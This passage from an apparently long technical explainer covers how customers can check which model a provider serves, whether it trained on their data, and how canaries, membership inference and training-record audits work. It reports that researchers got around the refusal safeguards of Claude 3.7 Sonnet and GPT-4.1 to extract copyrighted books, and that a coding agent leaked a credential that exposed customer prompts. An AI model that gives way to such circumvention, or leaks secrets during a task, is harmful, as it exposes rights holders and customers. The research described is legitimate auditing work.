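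Checking a random sample of answers catches habitual cheating, which is the kind that saves money. But if only one in 1,000 answers is checked, someone who tampers with a single answer would go undetected 99.9% of the time.

IMMACULATE, by Guo and colleagues, audits a sample of requests to ordinary floating-point models. The provider first commits to a full-precision version of its model. It then serves requests with its usual software, records the logits behind each choice of token, and sends a commitment to those logits with each answer. An auditor poses as a normal customer, reveals itself once the answer arrives, and requires the provider to prove how far the recorded logits were from those of the full-precision model.

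Small distances are normal, and large ones suggest a different model. With Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded a chosen threshold for 0.017% of tokens when the provider served the promised 16-bit version, 1.7% when it served an 8-bit version, and 11% when it served the much smaller Llama 3 8B instead.

To keep false alarms below an estimated one in 100,000 requests, the researchers set a strict rule for flagging a request. It caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of requests served in 8-bit form, depending on the model and the type of question, and between 42% and 99% of those served by a smaller model. The formula for N then has to include the detection rate d:

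N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − αd)

If the provider diverts 10% of requests and the auditor catches 1% of those, N is about 3,000. If the auditor catches 42%, N is 70. Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 audits per day and raising an alarm only when at least four requests are flagged. At the 1% detection rate, a provider that cheated on 10% of requests would have about a 35% chance of being caught on any given day, and around a two in a million chance of going undetected for 30 days.

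Recording the logits slowed the researchers' servers by 1% at most. But their prototype produces its evidence inside an Intel TDX enclave, one of the systems TEE.fail broke, and doesn't use a zero-knowledge proof. Even without one, an audit took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference on a GPU. A provider could replace the enclave with a zero-knowledge proof, but nobody has shown how much computation that would take for full-precision arithmetic.

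For an open-weight model, a customer with a reference copy can get evidence similar to a zero-knowledge proof by replaying a sample of answers, using only a seed from the provider. Proofs are mainly worth the extra computation when the weights are secret.

### A valid proof of a bad model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that an answer came from the model the provider committed to, but the provider chooses that model. Like an attested hash, the proof can't expose a small model that was sold under a large one's name from the start. Declaring the architecture gives only limited protection. *Hollow-LLM Attack* describes how a provider could choose weights that make most of a large declared network computationally trivial, so that it does only a small model's computation but can still produce a valid proof for the large one.

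A valid proof also does not make an answer true or safe. 孙 recounts an example from Anthropic in which a provider proves that a model spent at least a million tokens examining a software patch and found no vulnerability. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 could prove that in about two and a half hours. The customer would know that the search took place, but a weak model could search for a million tokens and miss an obvious flaw. Similarly, regulators could use proofs to confirm that a company's chips had served an approved model, but not that the company had no other chips training a new one.

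As with an attested hash, customers learn more from a commitment if an outside evaluator required proofs during its tests and published the commitment with the scores. Otherwise, the provider could submit one model for evaluation, commit to another, and prove that the second produced every answer customers received.

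## Can a customer test whether its data was used in training?

The methods described so far check which model answers a request, but not what the provider trained it on. A customer that suspects a provider of training on its contracts or source code has to look for traces of them in the model's behavior. Researchers call this membership inference, and they call the texts in a training set its members.

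Membership inference tests the null hypothesis that the provider trained the model without a given text against the alternative that it trained the model with that text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise with a thought experiment. The provider collects the text with its other data, then flips a coin to decide whether to delete the text before training. The customer sees only the finished model and has to infer whether the text was deleted.

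### From low loss to likelihood ratios

Training tends to raise the probability a model gives to its training texts. The simplest test therefore measures a text's loss, which is the average negative log probability of its tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69)/3, or about 0.92. The customer flags the text as likely training data if its loss is below some threshold.

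Some texts have a low loss because they are easy to predict, whether or not the model trained on them. A standard confidentiality clause will have a low loss in almost any model, while an unusual poem may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried the loss test on an image classifier, using equal numbers of images from inside and outside its training data. The test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be training data.

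Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), avoids this by comparing losses on the same example. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and records the text's loss in each. It then computes

Λ = p(loss | trained with the text) / p(loss | trained without the text)

Here "loss" is the text's loss in the model under test, and p is the height, at that loss, of a bell curve fitted to the losses from each group of reference models. Suppose the losses average 2.0 in the models trained with the text and 2.2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the model under test has a loss of 2.05, Λ is about 2.7, which means a loss of 2.05 is about 2.7 times as likely if the provider trained on the text as if it didn't. The tester flags the text when Λ exceeds a threshold.

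LiRA, a membership inference attack, identified ten times as many training records as earlier tests at low false positive rates. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard it as the best test of its kind at very low false positive rates.

A customer can't run LiRA on a frontier model. It requires tens or hundreds of reference models, which should be trained the same way as the model under test in everything except the text. Providers keep their data and methods secret, and training even one such model would cost far more than a customer could justify. The customer can't easily substitute other data either, because data with the same distribution is hard to assemble, as *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out. The cheaper tests use one existing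 model for comparison, or none.

### Results on language models

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five of the tests that take less computing power on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data is public and comes with a held-out set of similar texts, so the researchers knew which texts the models had seen. Except on computer code from GitHub, no test had an AUC above 0.6, and most AUCs were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

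The researchers attribute this partly to how developers train language models. The training set is enormous and the model usually goes through it about once, so a single text leaves little trace. Texts outside the training set also overlap with texts in it. On average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out arXiv papers also appeared somewhere in the training data. A customer's contracts pose the same problem, since a contract that wasn't in the training data may share most of its clauses with contracts that were.

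Earlier papers had reported much better results. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed why those results were unreliable. WikiMIA, one of the benchmarks, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from 2023 onward. They built "blind" classifiers, which judge the texts without querying a model. One that used only the words in each text caught 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best published test, which did query a model, caught 43.2%.

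Blind classifiers, which see the text but not the model, beat the best published results on all eight datasets tested, though in some cases only narrowly. Even texts written a month apart differed in detectable ways. ArXiv papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a formatting label for a conference with a March deadline. A test can therefore appear to detect training data when it is only distinguishing old texts from new ones.

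The tests that used little compute might have been too weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to run LiRA properly, mostly with 128 reference models. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members of one model's training set, 287 were not members.

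*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) is the most carefully controlled study of 2026. The researchers repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training recipe. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by type, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. They compared their run with the institute's own, which used the same data in the same order except for the replaced pieces.

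In the main test, which covered 4,832 pairs, the model saw each inserted document once. This raised the probability of the document's tokens by about 2% on average. A test that compared the model with its twin had an AUC of 0.767, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 3.8% of the documents used in training. Allowing for the noise in each document's score raised the share caught to 8.8%. Also setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised it to 31.4%, though only 12.5% of arXiv papers were caught. Tests without a comparison model never caught more than 1.6% with a single threshold.

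The twin test detected papers more often when the model had seen them more than once. With a threshold set for arXiv papers alone, it detected 6% of papers seen once, 14% of those seen twice, 41% of those seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each rests on about 100 pairs. A system prompt that a customer sends with every request could be easier to detect than a confidential report sent once, if the provider trained on the customer's requests and didn't remove duplicates.

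Training a model to follow instructions doesn't erase the evidence. After the researchers trained both models this way with the official recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

### Tests on closed models

The tests above need the log probability of each token in the text, which most of the leading closed models don't provide. A customer who sees only the model's text output needs thousands of samples to notice a small change in one token's probability, as the first section explained. Rare words take even more samples. A word with a probability of one in 10,000 usually wouldn't appear in 1,000 samples, so the customer couldn't tell whether training had doubled its probability.

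Researchers have developed tests that use only the text a model generates. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes one that gives the model the beginning of a document, samples several continuations and measures how closely they resemble the real one. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports that another text-only test, SimMIA, rivals methods that use a model's internal information. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) describes a test that estimates word probabilities from generated text, and reports the best text-only results on open models. The paper still calls a reliable and theoretically grounded text-only test "an open problem".

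Some researchers have tried such tests on closed production models. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026), for example, queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. But outsiders don't have these models' training sets, so they have to assume which texts were included, typically from publication dates or sources. Any accuracy figure for a closed model depends on those assumptions, which can be badly misleading, as the blind classifiers show.

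### What a flag is worth

Suppose a customer has 1,000 documents, and the provider trained its model on 100 of them. A test detects 5% of used documents at a 1% false positive rate, slightly better than the twin test's 3.8%. It flags 5 of the 100 used documents and 9 of the 900 unused ones, so 9 of the 14 flags are wrong.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how many documents the provider used:

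| Documents used, out of 1,000 | Used and flagged | Unused but flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 5 | 83% |
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 5% |

The customer doesn't know which row applies, since that is what it is trying to find out.

The provider may still have used a document that the test doesn't flag. In the original example, the test leaves 986 documents unflagged, and the provider used 95 of them. The chance that the provider used an unflagged document therefore falls only from 10% to 9.6%.

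If 100 documents were used in training, the test would need a false positive rate of about 0.03% for 95% of its flags to be correct, assuming it still caught 5% of used documents. In practice it would catch fewer. When Banaei and colleagues lowered the false positive rate of their basic twin test from 1% to 0.1%, the share of used documents it caught fell from 3.8% to 0.19%.

### Why the false positive rate is unknown

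The example takes the 1% false positive rate as given. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody outside the provider can establish such a rate for a production model, so membership inference can't prove that the provider used a text. For a text x, the rate is

FPR = Pr[the test flags x | the provider trained without x]

This probability covers all the models that the provider might have produced without x, given the randomness of training. The customer would need a sample of those models to estimate it, but has access to only one model and doesn't know whether that one was trained with x.

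The obvious substitute is to count how often the test flags other texts that the provider can't have used, but this measures the false positive rate for those texts, not for x. Suppose chance events in training lead half of all models trained without x to assign it unusually high probability, while no model does so for any other unused text. The substitute would then give a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate for x is 50%.

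The other texts are also likely to differ from x. If the customer uses texts written after the model's training cutoff, the test may detect differences in date and topic rather than whether x was in the training data. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem, but then the customer can test only documents from that narrow period. The official cutoff may also be inaccurate, or the provider may have last collected that source a year earlier, in which case none of the documents were in the training data.

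A third option is to test whether the model assigns a higher probability to a published text than to its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object to this test with an invented history of *Harry Potter*, in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, the model will still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version of the text than to the "Leo Osborne" version, because it learned about the books from those other pages. The customer would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained on the books.

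In the OLMo 2 experiment, arXiv papers that neither model was trained on were about 4% more likely per token under the retrained model than under its twin, probably because the retrained model was trained on other arXiv papers. Training on a paper itself added only about 2% more. A customer that compared two models without also testing similar documents that neither was trained on could easily mistake the first effect for evidence that its own data was used.

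### Replies to the argument

Zhang and colleagues accept that membership inference is sound when researchers control the training. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues could measure false positives directly because coin flips decided which documents went in. The test did not need an exact twin of the model for comparison. When they used another official run, trained on the same data in a different random order, the AUC was still 0.745. An earlier checkpoint of the model, which an outsider might be able to get, gave only 0.603. To do better, a customer would need the provider's data and training recipe, so this approach works mainly for open models and for providers that test themselves.

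*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical methods for estimating effects without a randomized experiment. The researchers treat inclusion in the training set like a medical treatment and correct for differences between the texts that were included and those that weren't, so they can estimate a test's error rates without retraining the model. The correction assumes that they have measured every relevant difference between the groups, and that any text of the kind studied could have ended up in either group. A strict date cutoff makes the second assumption doubtful, because no text written after it could have been in the training set. The method also estimates averages over many texts. The researchers acknowledge that it can't identify the effect for an individual text, because nobody observes the same model both with and without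 that text. The method is therefore a good answer to the claim that nobody can evaluate these tests, but it doesn't help a customer prove that the provider used a particular document.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes to control the false identification rate, the expected share of non-members on a list of suspected members. This rate is closer to what an accuser needs than the false positive rate, but limiting it can leave the list almost empty. Banaei and colleagues applied a similar 5% limit to pools in which half the documents were members. With a single comparison group for all types of document, the basic twin test flagged no documents. The version that allowed for noise flagged 54 of the 4,832 members and three non-members. When members made up 5% of the pool or less, it flagged essentially none.

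*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to generate comparison text for some data. Many documents already contain random strings, such as hashes and shortened web addresses, and anyone can generate more of the same kind. If the model assigns the real string a much higher probability than thousands of new ones, differences in date or topic can't explain the gap. This meets the standard set by Zhang and colleagues, who accept tests based on randomly chosen planted text, covered in the next section. But the method works only for data that contains such strings, and if a string also appears on other websites, the provider could have collected it there.

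### Getting the model to reproduce the text

The strongest positive evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. In their formal account, Zhang and colleagues treat this as a membership test with a tiny false positive rate, roughly

FPR ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

If each word in a 100-word passage could plausibly have been either of two words, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible passages, or about 10³⁰. Even after a million prompts, the chance of getting the right one by luck would be around 10⁻²⁴. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that all continuations are about equally likely, but the margin is enormous. The formula doesn't apply to predictable text, such as a list of numbers, or to a prompt that contains the passage. A customer should therefore start a new conversation, supply only a short opening and switch off access to files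 and web search.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four closed models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model a short opening from a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers first had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words. The table gives the largest share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered from each model in a single run.

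| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking of how much the models memorized. They also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. As expected, none could continue its opening.

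Shorter matches are weaker evidence. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) warns that a model may complete a text verbatim even if that exact text was not in its training set. A model might assemble a sentence or two from near-copies and overlapping fragments, but that could hardly explain 9,000 consecutive words of a novel.

Extraction also doesn't show where the provider got the text. If a customer has published a report on its website, a model that reproduces the report may have been trained on the public copy, and the provider may have kept its promise not to train on API data. Extraction is much stronger evidence when the customer has sent the document to only one provider and never published it.

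### When extraction fails

Such private documents are also the least likely to be extracted from a model. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorized, but in most of their experiments they recovered no more than 10% of the book. With *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, they couldn't get any of the four models past the first step, although the book is in Books3, a collection that developers have widely used for training. This doesn't show that the four developers left the book out of their training data.

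A model can also refuse to output text it has memorized. GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing *Harry Potter* at the end of the first chapter, but its refusals were inconsistent, and it sometimes fulfilled the same request after a delay. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can restore verbatim recall of copyrighted books.

Other texts affect a model but can't practically be extracted from it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data and tried to extract the 713 that actually were. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

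## Can planted text or whole datasets give stronger evidence?

A customer can't tell how often a membership test would wrongly flag its contracts, because it has no model that the provider trained without them. The customer can get around this by choosing at random which text the provider sees. Researchers call a unique random text planted for this purpose a canary.

### Why a random draw helps

Suppose a customer writes 1,000 versions of a sentence about an invented client, each with a different made-up project name. The customer picks one at random, includes it in prompts to the provider and keeps the other 999 private. When the provider releases a new model, the customer measures the model's loss on all 1,000 versions and ranks the versions from lowest loss to highest.

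If the provider didn't train on the prompts, the model has no connection to the customer's draw. The drawn version is then equally likely to land at any rank, so the p-value is

p = r / N

where r is the drawn version's rank and N is the number of versions. If it ranks first, p is 1/1,000. If it ranks 30th, p is 0.03.

Some project names are easier to predict than others, but this doesn't bias the test. A model may give "Project Bluebird" a higher probability than "Project Qvist" whatever data it trained on, and the chance that the customer drew the model's most probable name is still 1 in 1,000. The randomness comes from the customer's draw, not the provider's training, so the customer needs only one model. This is why Zhang and colleagues accept tests of this kind.

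To run the ranking, the customer needs the log probability of every token in a text it supplies. Log probabilities for only the model's output aren't enough. Anyone can compute log probabilities for supplied text with an open-weight model, but most leading closed models don't return them.

A customer who sees only text can end the canary with a random six-digit number and ask the model to complete the sentence. There are a million possible numbers, so the chance that 100 guesses include the right one by luck is at most 1 in 10,000, even if the model produces some numbers more often than others.

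The completion test is much less sensitive than the ranking. Suppose training raises the probability of the right number from one in a million to one in 100,000. The total log probability rises by about 2.3, which could move the canary well up the ranking, but 100 guesses would find the number only 0.1% of the time.

The customer could instead show the model ten versions of each canary in random order and ask which one is familiar. With 20 canaries, a model that wasn't trained on them would pick about two correctly, and the chance of it picking seven or more is about 0.002. Each canary counts only once, because asking about the same one 50 times mostly measures the same preference again. Training on the canaries may affect a model too faintly for it to identify them, so a failure would be only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on them.

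### How many repetitions a canary needs

Mapmakers used to add streets that didn't exist to help them recognize copies of their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same idea on CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that a partner team was training from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. In each of 7,500 public-domain books, they planted a trap, a unique sequence of text 25, 50 or 100 tokens long, inserting it between 1 and 1,000 times at random places. They also generated similar traps and left them out of the training data to measure how the model scored text it had never seen.

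Short and medium-length traps were undetectable even after 100 repetitions. Traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.748, meaning the test ranked a planted trap as more likely to be in the training data than an unused one about three times in four. Training covered the trapped books twice, so it included each of these traps 2,000 times. The books averaged 98,000 tokens, so adding 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap would roughly double the length of an average book.

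More surprising text, as measured by perplexity (the exponential of the loss), was easier to detect. For the long traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 at low perplexity to 0.8 at high perplexity.

A test with an AUC of 0.75 gives weak evidence about one book, but an owner with many documents can combine the results. Suppose a publisher plants a trap in each of 50 books and keeps one unused trap for each as a comparison. If the model never trained on the books, the planted trap should score higher than the unused one in about 25 of the 50 pairs. With an AUC of 0.75, it would score higher in about 37, and the probability of getting 37 or more by chance is about one in 2,000.

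The number of repetitions needed to detect a text in one experiment doesn't transfer directly to another model. In the OLMo 2 experiment from the previous section, eight exposures were enough to detect most papers. But Banaei and colleagues compared the model with a near-identical one and inserted the papers late in training, and a customer can do neither.

Repetition also makes a canary easier to remove. Developers often delete duplicate text before training, which could reduce 1,000 identical copies to one. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly from each other, to avoid this. Developers may also filter out text that is in the wrong language, has too many special characters, or has high perplexity. The most surprising traps are the easiest for a perplexity filter to detect. The paper argues that traps resemble human writing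 so closely that a filter strict enough to remove them would probably damage the model too, but it doesn't test the full range of filters. It also accepts that a developer who knows about the traps and wants to remove them probably can.

### Testing a whole dataset

STAMP, a method for owners of documents or benchmarks, uses readable prose instead of odd strings. The owner has a language model rephrase each document several times and gives each version a watermark based on a different secret key. Each watermark slightly favors certain words, so the wording differs throughout, but the meaning stays the same. The owner publishes one version of each document and keeps the others private, then later compares the provider's model's loss on the published and private versions across the whole collection.

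The owner can make the p-value exact by choosing at random which version of each document to publish. With 200 documents in four versions each, the published version would have the lowest loss for about 50 of them by chance. If it had the lowest loss for 75, the probability of a result at least that extreme arising by chance would be less than one in 10,000. A model could produce this result without having memorized a sentence of any document.

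LLM Dataset Inference, a method by Maini and colleagues, works on documents that the owner has already released. The tester computes many membership scores for each text in the suspect set and in a comparison set that the provider can't have used. The tester then uses part of the data to learn which scores best separate the two sets, and tests whether those scores also separate them in the rest of the data.

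Pooling documents can reveal an effect too small to detect in any one document. Suppose training lowers a document's loss by 0.02 on average, while losses vary between documents with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 2,000 documents in each set, the difference is about 3.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.0008.

But pooling magnifies any other difference between the sets just as much. If the comparison documents are unpublished drafts whose loss is 0.02 higher because the writing is rougher, a provider that never trained on the published documents would fail the test with the same p-value, and collecting more documents would make the false accusation look more certain. The objections that Zhang and colleagues raise to unpublished drafts therefore apply to whole datasets too, as do the blind classifiers of Das and colleagues.

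A business that plans ahead can avoid this. It can take 4,000 similar support tickets, split them at random, send half to the provider and withhold the other half. Any difference between the halves is then due to chance, which the p-value accounts for.

Oren and colleagues designed a test for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a developer trains a model on the questions used to measure it. The order of the questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary. When it is, a model that wasn't trained on the file should be no more likely to assign the highest probability to the published order than to any other. The tester computes the log probability the model assigns to the file in its published order and in, for example, 999 random orders. If the published order is the most likely of the 1,000, the p-value is 1/1,000.

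The ordering test detects only whether the model learned the order of the questions, so it would miss a developer that shuffled them before training. A benchmark sorted by topic or difficulty can also produce a false alarm, because a model might assign a higher probability to a sensible order without having seen it. The benchmark's owner can prevent this by shuffling the questions before publishing them. Like STAMP and dataset inference, the test normally requires log probabilities.

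### A planting protocol for a business

A business that sees only a model's text output, and whose provider has promised not to train on its prompts, could start by planting 50 canaries in those prompts. Each would be a short, ordinary-looking paragraph about an invented client, ending in a random six-digit reference number. Strings that look like passwords or personal data are a poor choice because the provider may remove them before training.

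The business should send each canary many times over several months, spread through its normal traffic. The opening words and the number should stay the same, but the surrounding text should change each time so that the copies are harder to detect as duplicates. Sending 1,000 copies of a 100-token paragraph costs 50 cents at $5 per million tokens.

A business should send each canary by one route only. If it uses both a reseller and the provider's own API, it needs a different set of canaries for each, or it won't know which company kept the prompts. It should keep the canaries out of public documents, shared code and messages to other AI services. It should also save proof that it hadn't opted in to sharing data.

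Before sending anything, the business should write down the paragraphs, the method for drawing the numbers, the number of guesses it will allow, and the result it will count as evidence. Otherwise it could try many tests and report only the one that worked. To convince a skeptic that it didn't choose convenient numbers, it can commit to the method first, then derive the numbers from something it doesn't control, such as a public lottery draw. It should then hash the complete file and have an independent timestamping service or a notary date the hash before the first canary goes out. It should log every request, with the date, account, model and privacy settings.

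Testing the model already on sale can't reveal training on the new prompts, but it makes a good control. If that model completes a canary, something is wrong with the test. To check for that training, the business should wait until the provider releases a model whose training data extends past the planting period. It should test that model from a new account, with web search, file access and memory switched off, because a model can also repeat a canary it has just looked up.

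With 100 guesses for each of 50 canaries, the chance of getting one number right by luck is at most one in 200, and the chance of getting two right is about one in 80,000. If the business repeats the test on five models, it should multiply these probabilities by five. One correct number would justify a second test with reserve canaries, and two or more would justify asking the provider for a formal explanation.

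The business could run the more sensitive ranking test if the provider returned the necessary log probabilities. But the ranking requires sending all 1,000 versions to the provider, including the unused ones. If the provider then trained on its logs, it would be training on every version, which would weaken the next test. The business therefore needs a fresh set of versions for each test.

### Two million planted secrets

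Planted text can also help detect when someone uses secrets taken from prompts. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (November 2026), HD Moore of the security company Dragos described planting fake secrets in about two million prompts, which his team sent to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos could trace each use to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

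The team found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attacker took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 cloud keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that some stolen requests had been rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. At the other two providers, some stolen requests carried the Zero Data Retention flag, which is supposed to mean the provider doesn't store the prompt.

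Other leaks required no break-in. Sellers on an inference marketplace offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and read what customers sent. One router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to that marketplace, though its operator told Dragos this had stopped. The team also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which could by itself make the advertised model fail some of the output tests described earlier.

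A Chinese AI lab fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as no data collection or Zero Data Retention. Dragos's post didn't name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax. One link turned up in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so it inferred that whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the prompt.

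MiniMax replied on November 24, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and opened some automatically. It said it had disabled this on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the links, and found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties. If the chat message came from MiniMax, the logged links could explain it even if the company had not stored the whole prompt. But keeping links from requests marked for zero retention seems inconsistent with that promise.

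Together AI gave a different explanation for its own leak. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent put a credential in a public code repository, and an intruder used it to download customers' prompts, including five of the planted credentials. Together said it had collected these samples with authorization for software testing. Phala also published an incident report, and Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed. OpenRouter said it was adapting the researchers' method for continuous checks and would require validation before restoring any provider's zero-retention status.

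The campaign detected only people and programs that opened a link or tried a key. A provider could train on all two million prompts without doing either, and Dragos would see nothing. A fetched link doesn't show training either, since a security scanner may have opened it. But a provider that keeps prompts it promised not to store could train on them, so a business that finds evidence of this has good reason to run the slower test with canaries. The business should put the canaries in separate prompts from the links and keys, because a thief who posts a stolen prompt online could put its canary into another company's training data.

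### What each result is worth

A positive result from a canary test can be strong evidence even if the test misses most training, because its false positive rate is known and very low. Suppose a business thinks there is a 20% chance that its provider trains on its prompts, and its test would detect such training 10% of the time, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. A positive result would raise that estimate to 96%, while a negative one would lower it only to 18.4%.

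A negative result is weak evidence that a provider doesn't use customers' prompts, because many uses leave no canary to find. The provider might train on a sample that happens to miss the canaries, remove them as duplicates, or train on conversation summaries that omit the reference numbers. It might also save the prompts for a model it hasn't released yet.

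## Can a provider prove what it did not train on?

Tests from the outside miss most training, but a provider could let an auditor inspect its data files, logs and earlier versions of the model. The auditor could then confirm fairly easily that the provider trained on a certain dataset. To confirm that it did not train on a customer's contract, the auditor would also have to know that these records are complete.

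### A complete list

Call the data that the provider actually used D, and the list that it shows the auditor L. The customer wants to know that its document is not in D. If the auditor searches L and doesn't find the document, that settles the matter only if

D ⊆ L

which means that everything the provider used is on the list. One unlisted file among millions could make the conclusion wrong, and the auditor wouldn't learn of it by reading L.

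Searching the list is the easy part, and a provider can let a customer do this without revealing the other documents. The provider hashes every document, sorts the hashes and commits to the sorted list with a Merkle tree. Suppose the hash of the customer's contract begins with 5b. The provider reveals two neighboring hashes that begin with 4e and 61. Since the list is sorted, the contract's hash can't be in it. But adding one comma to the contract would change its hash, so this rules out only an identical copy.

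### Training without the text

A customer's text can also influence a model without appearing in the training data. Suppose a customer's engineers use a model to fix an unusual fault in a billing system. The provider could have another model summarize the sessions and train on the summary, or have it invent similar faults as training exercises. An employee who reviewed the sessions could write a new training problem based on them. The provider could also use only the engineers' ratings to make similar answers more or less likely. A search of the training data for the original text would find nothing in any of these cases.

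Providers' terms allow some indirect use of customer data for training. Anthropic says on its page for commercial products that it may train on the feedback users send with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, after removing the link to the user and the customer. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch the buttons off. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) says the company may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. When a consumer sends feedback, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years.

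Removing a customer's name from records protects privacy, but the provider can then no longer look up which records came from that customer, so it is harder to prove later that it didn't train on that customer's data.

### Replaying a training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to settle who trained a model, for instance after a theft. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) every k steps and records its settings and which examples it used at each step. A verifier later picks some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the k steps with the recorded examples, and accepts the interval if

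distance(recomputed weights, recorded weights) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences between machines. To save work, the verifier checks the intervals where the weights changed the most.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record should take at least as much computation as training the model. *Adversarial Examples for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) and *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) demonstrated forgeries that take less. The forger generally starts from a finished model and constructs a false history that leads to it, exploiting the tolerance and the intervals that the verifier is unlikely to check.

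A provider accused of using a customer's data has a different reason to forge its training record. It did train the model but wants to hide some of the examples. For example, a model with a single weight might learn the average of the numbers in each batch. A batch of 1 and 5 would move the weight as far as a batch of 2 and 4, because both average 3. A provider that trained on 1 and 5 could record 2 and 4, and the replay would match.

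Exact coincidences of this kind are much harder to find in a network with billions of weights, but the forger only has to get within δ. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a forger could do this for small image classifiers, and concluded that the weights alone can't establish which data produced them. The auditor therefore has to fix the data before training starts, or at least prevent the provider from choosing the record afterwards.

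### Checking the data as well as the computation

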